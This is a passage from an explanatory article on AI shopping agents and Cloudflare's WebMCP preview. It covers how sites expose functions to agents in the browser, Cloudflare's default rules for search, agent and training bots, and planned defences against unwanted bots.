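Agents may also make fraud harder for shops to detect. Filling in a form within a second, for example, can be a sign of a thief using a stolen card, but an honest customer's agent may do the same. Roberts writes that merchants and payment companies still have to learn how to deal with fraud by agents, and that regulators still have to write rules.

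### Turning on WebMCP with one switch

To use Cloudflare's August preview, a site's owner opens the "Agent Readiness" page in Cloudflare's dashboard and switches WebMCP on. Rowe explains what happens next:

1. When someone requests a page, Cloudflare adds one line to the HTML on its way to the visitor.
2. That line loads a small script, which checks whether the browser supports WebMCP. If it doesn't, the script stops and the page works as before.
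3. If the browser does support it, the script registers the functions that the owner has chosen.
4. An agent in that browser can then list the functions and call them.

Both sets of functions in the preview are on by default. The image functions report who made an image without checking the digital signature, and label the result as unverified so that an agent doesn't mistake it for proof.

If a shop has an MCP server, the script first fetches that server's list of tools. When an agent calls one, the browser sends the request to the shop with the visitor's existing login. A logged-in customer's agent could look up that customer's orders if the server has a tool for it. Before switching this on, the shop should check which tools can change an order or spend money.

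Cloudflare wants agents to use sites directly instead of relying on crawlers' copies. InfoQ's *CloudFlare Previews Automatic WebMCP Support for Web Pages* (2026) notes that this lets the original site keep its visitors and its control over them. Cloudflare may later add functions, such as content search, for sites without an MCP server. Rowe suggests testing the functions with Browser Run, and Kitesurf should be able to call them too.

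### What a site owner on Cloudflare can set

Every Cloudflare customer, including those on the free plan, can set separate rules for three kinds of AI bot. For each, the owner can allow it, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with ads. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced new defaults for domains that join from 15 September:

| Kind of bot | What it does | Default for new domains |
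|---|---|---|
| Search | Indexes pages so that it can answer questions later | Allowed |
| Agent | Acts for a person in real time, for example by fetching a page for a chatbot or operating a browser | Blocked on pages with ads |
| Training | Collects content to train AI models | Blocked on pages with ads |

Cloudflare treats an ad as a sign that a site wants human visitors, according to The Decoder. FutureCIO reports that the defaults also apply to existing customers on the free plan who haven't changed their settings. Cloudflare gave customers until 15 September to opt out in advance.

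Most kettle shops don't show other companies' ads, so they would stay open to agents by default, but a magazine that reviews kettles and is funded by advertising would not. The agent might therefore be able to buy a kettle but not read the reviews that would help it choose one. The description of the "Agent" category in Cloudflare's changelog (Cloudflare, 2026) includes browser-use agents, which should cover Kitesurf, though the description doesn't name it.

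The settings can also conflict. An owner who turns on WebMCP but leaves agents blocked on pages with ads may be offering functions that many agents can't reach. A rule against training can affect search too, because, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, it also blocks crawlers that collect pages for both purposes. The Decoder gives Googlebot as an example, so owners who depend on Google should check the effect before they block training.

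Large customers that pay for Cloudflare's Enterprise Bot Management also get a searchable directory of known bots and a dashboard that shows how much value each crawler sends back to the business, according to Cloudflare's *More visibility into bot traffic with BotBase and Attribution Business Insights* (2026). The directory has a "Transact" category, presumably for bots that make purchases. Customers can't use the directory's new categories directly in their firewall rules, which still rely on the older ones.

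Cloudflare also planned to add less predictable defences in late 2026. Lee and Elmore explain that if a site always refuses a bot in the same way, the bot's developer can learn from the refusal and adjust the bot until it gets through. A site could instead block, challenge or admit suspicious bots at random. It could also lead them into an endless maze of AI-generated pages, or show them false prices and stock levels.

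False prices could easily hurt a real customer. If a shop mistook a shopper's agent for a scraper and showed it $60 for a $36 kettle, the agent would report the wrong price and the shop would lose the sale without knowing why. Lee and Elmore propose putting agents that shop for a user in a queue, which slows them down when there are too many but still lets them in.
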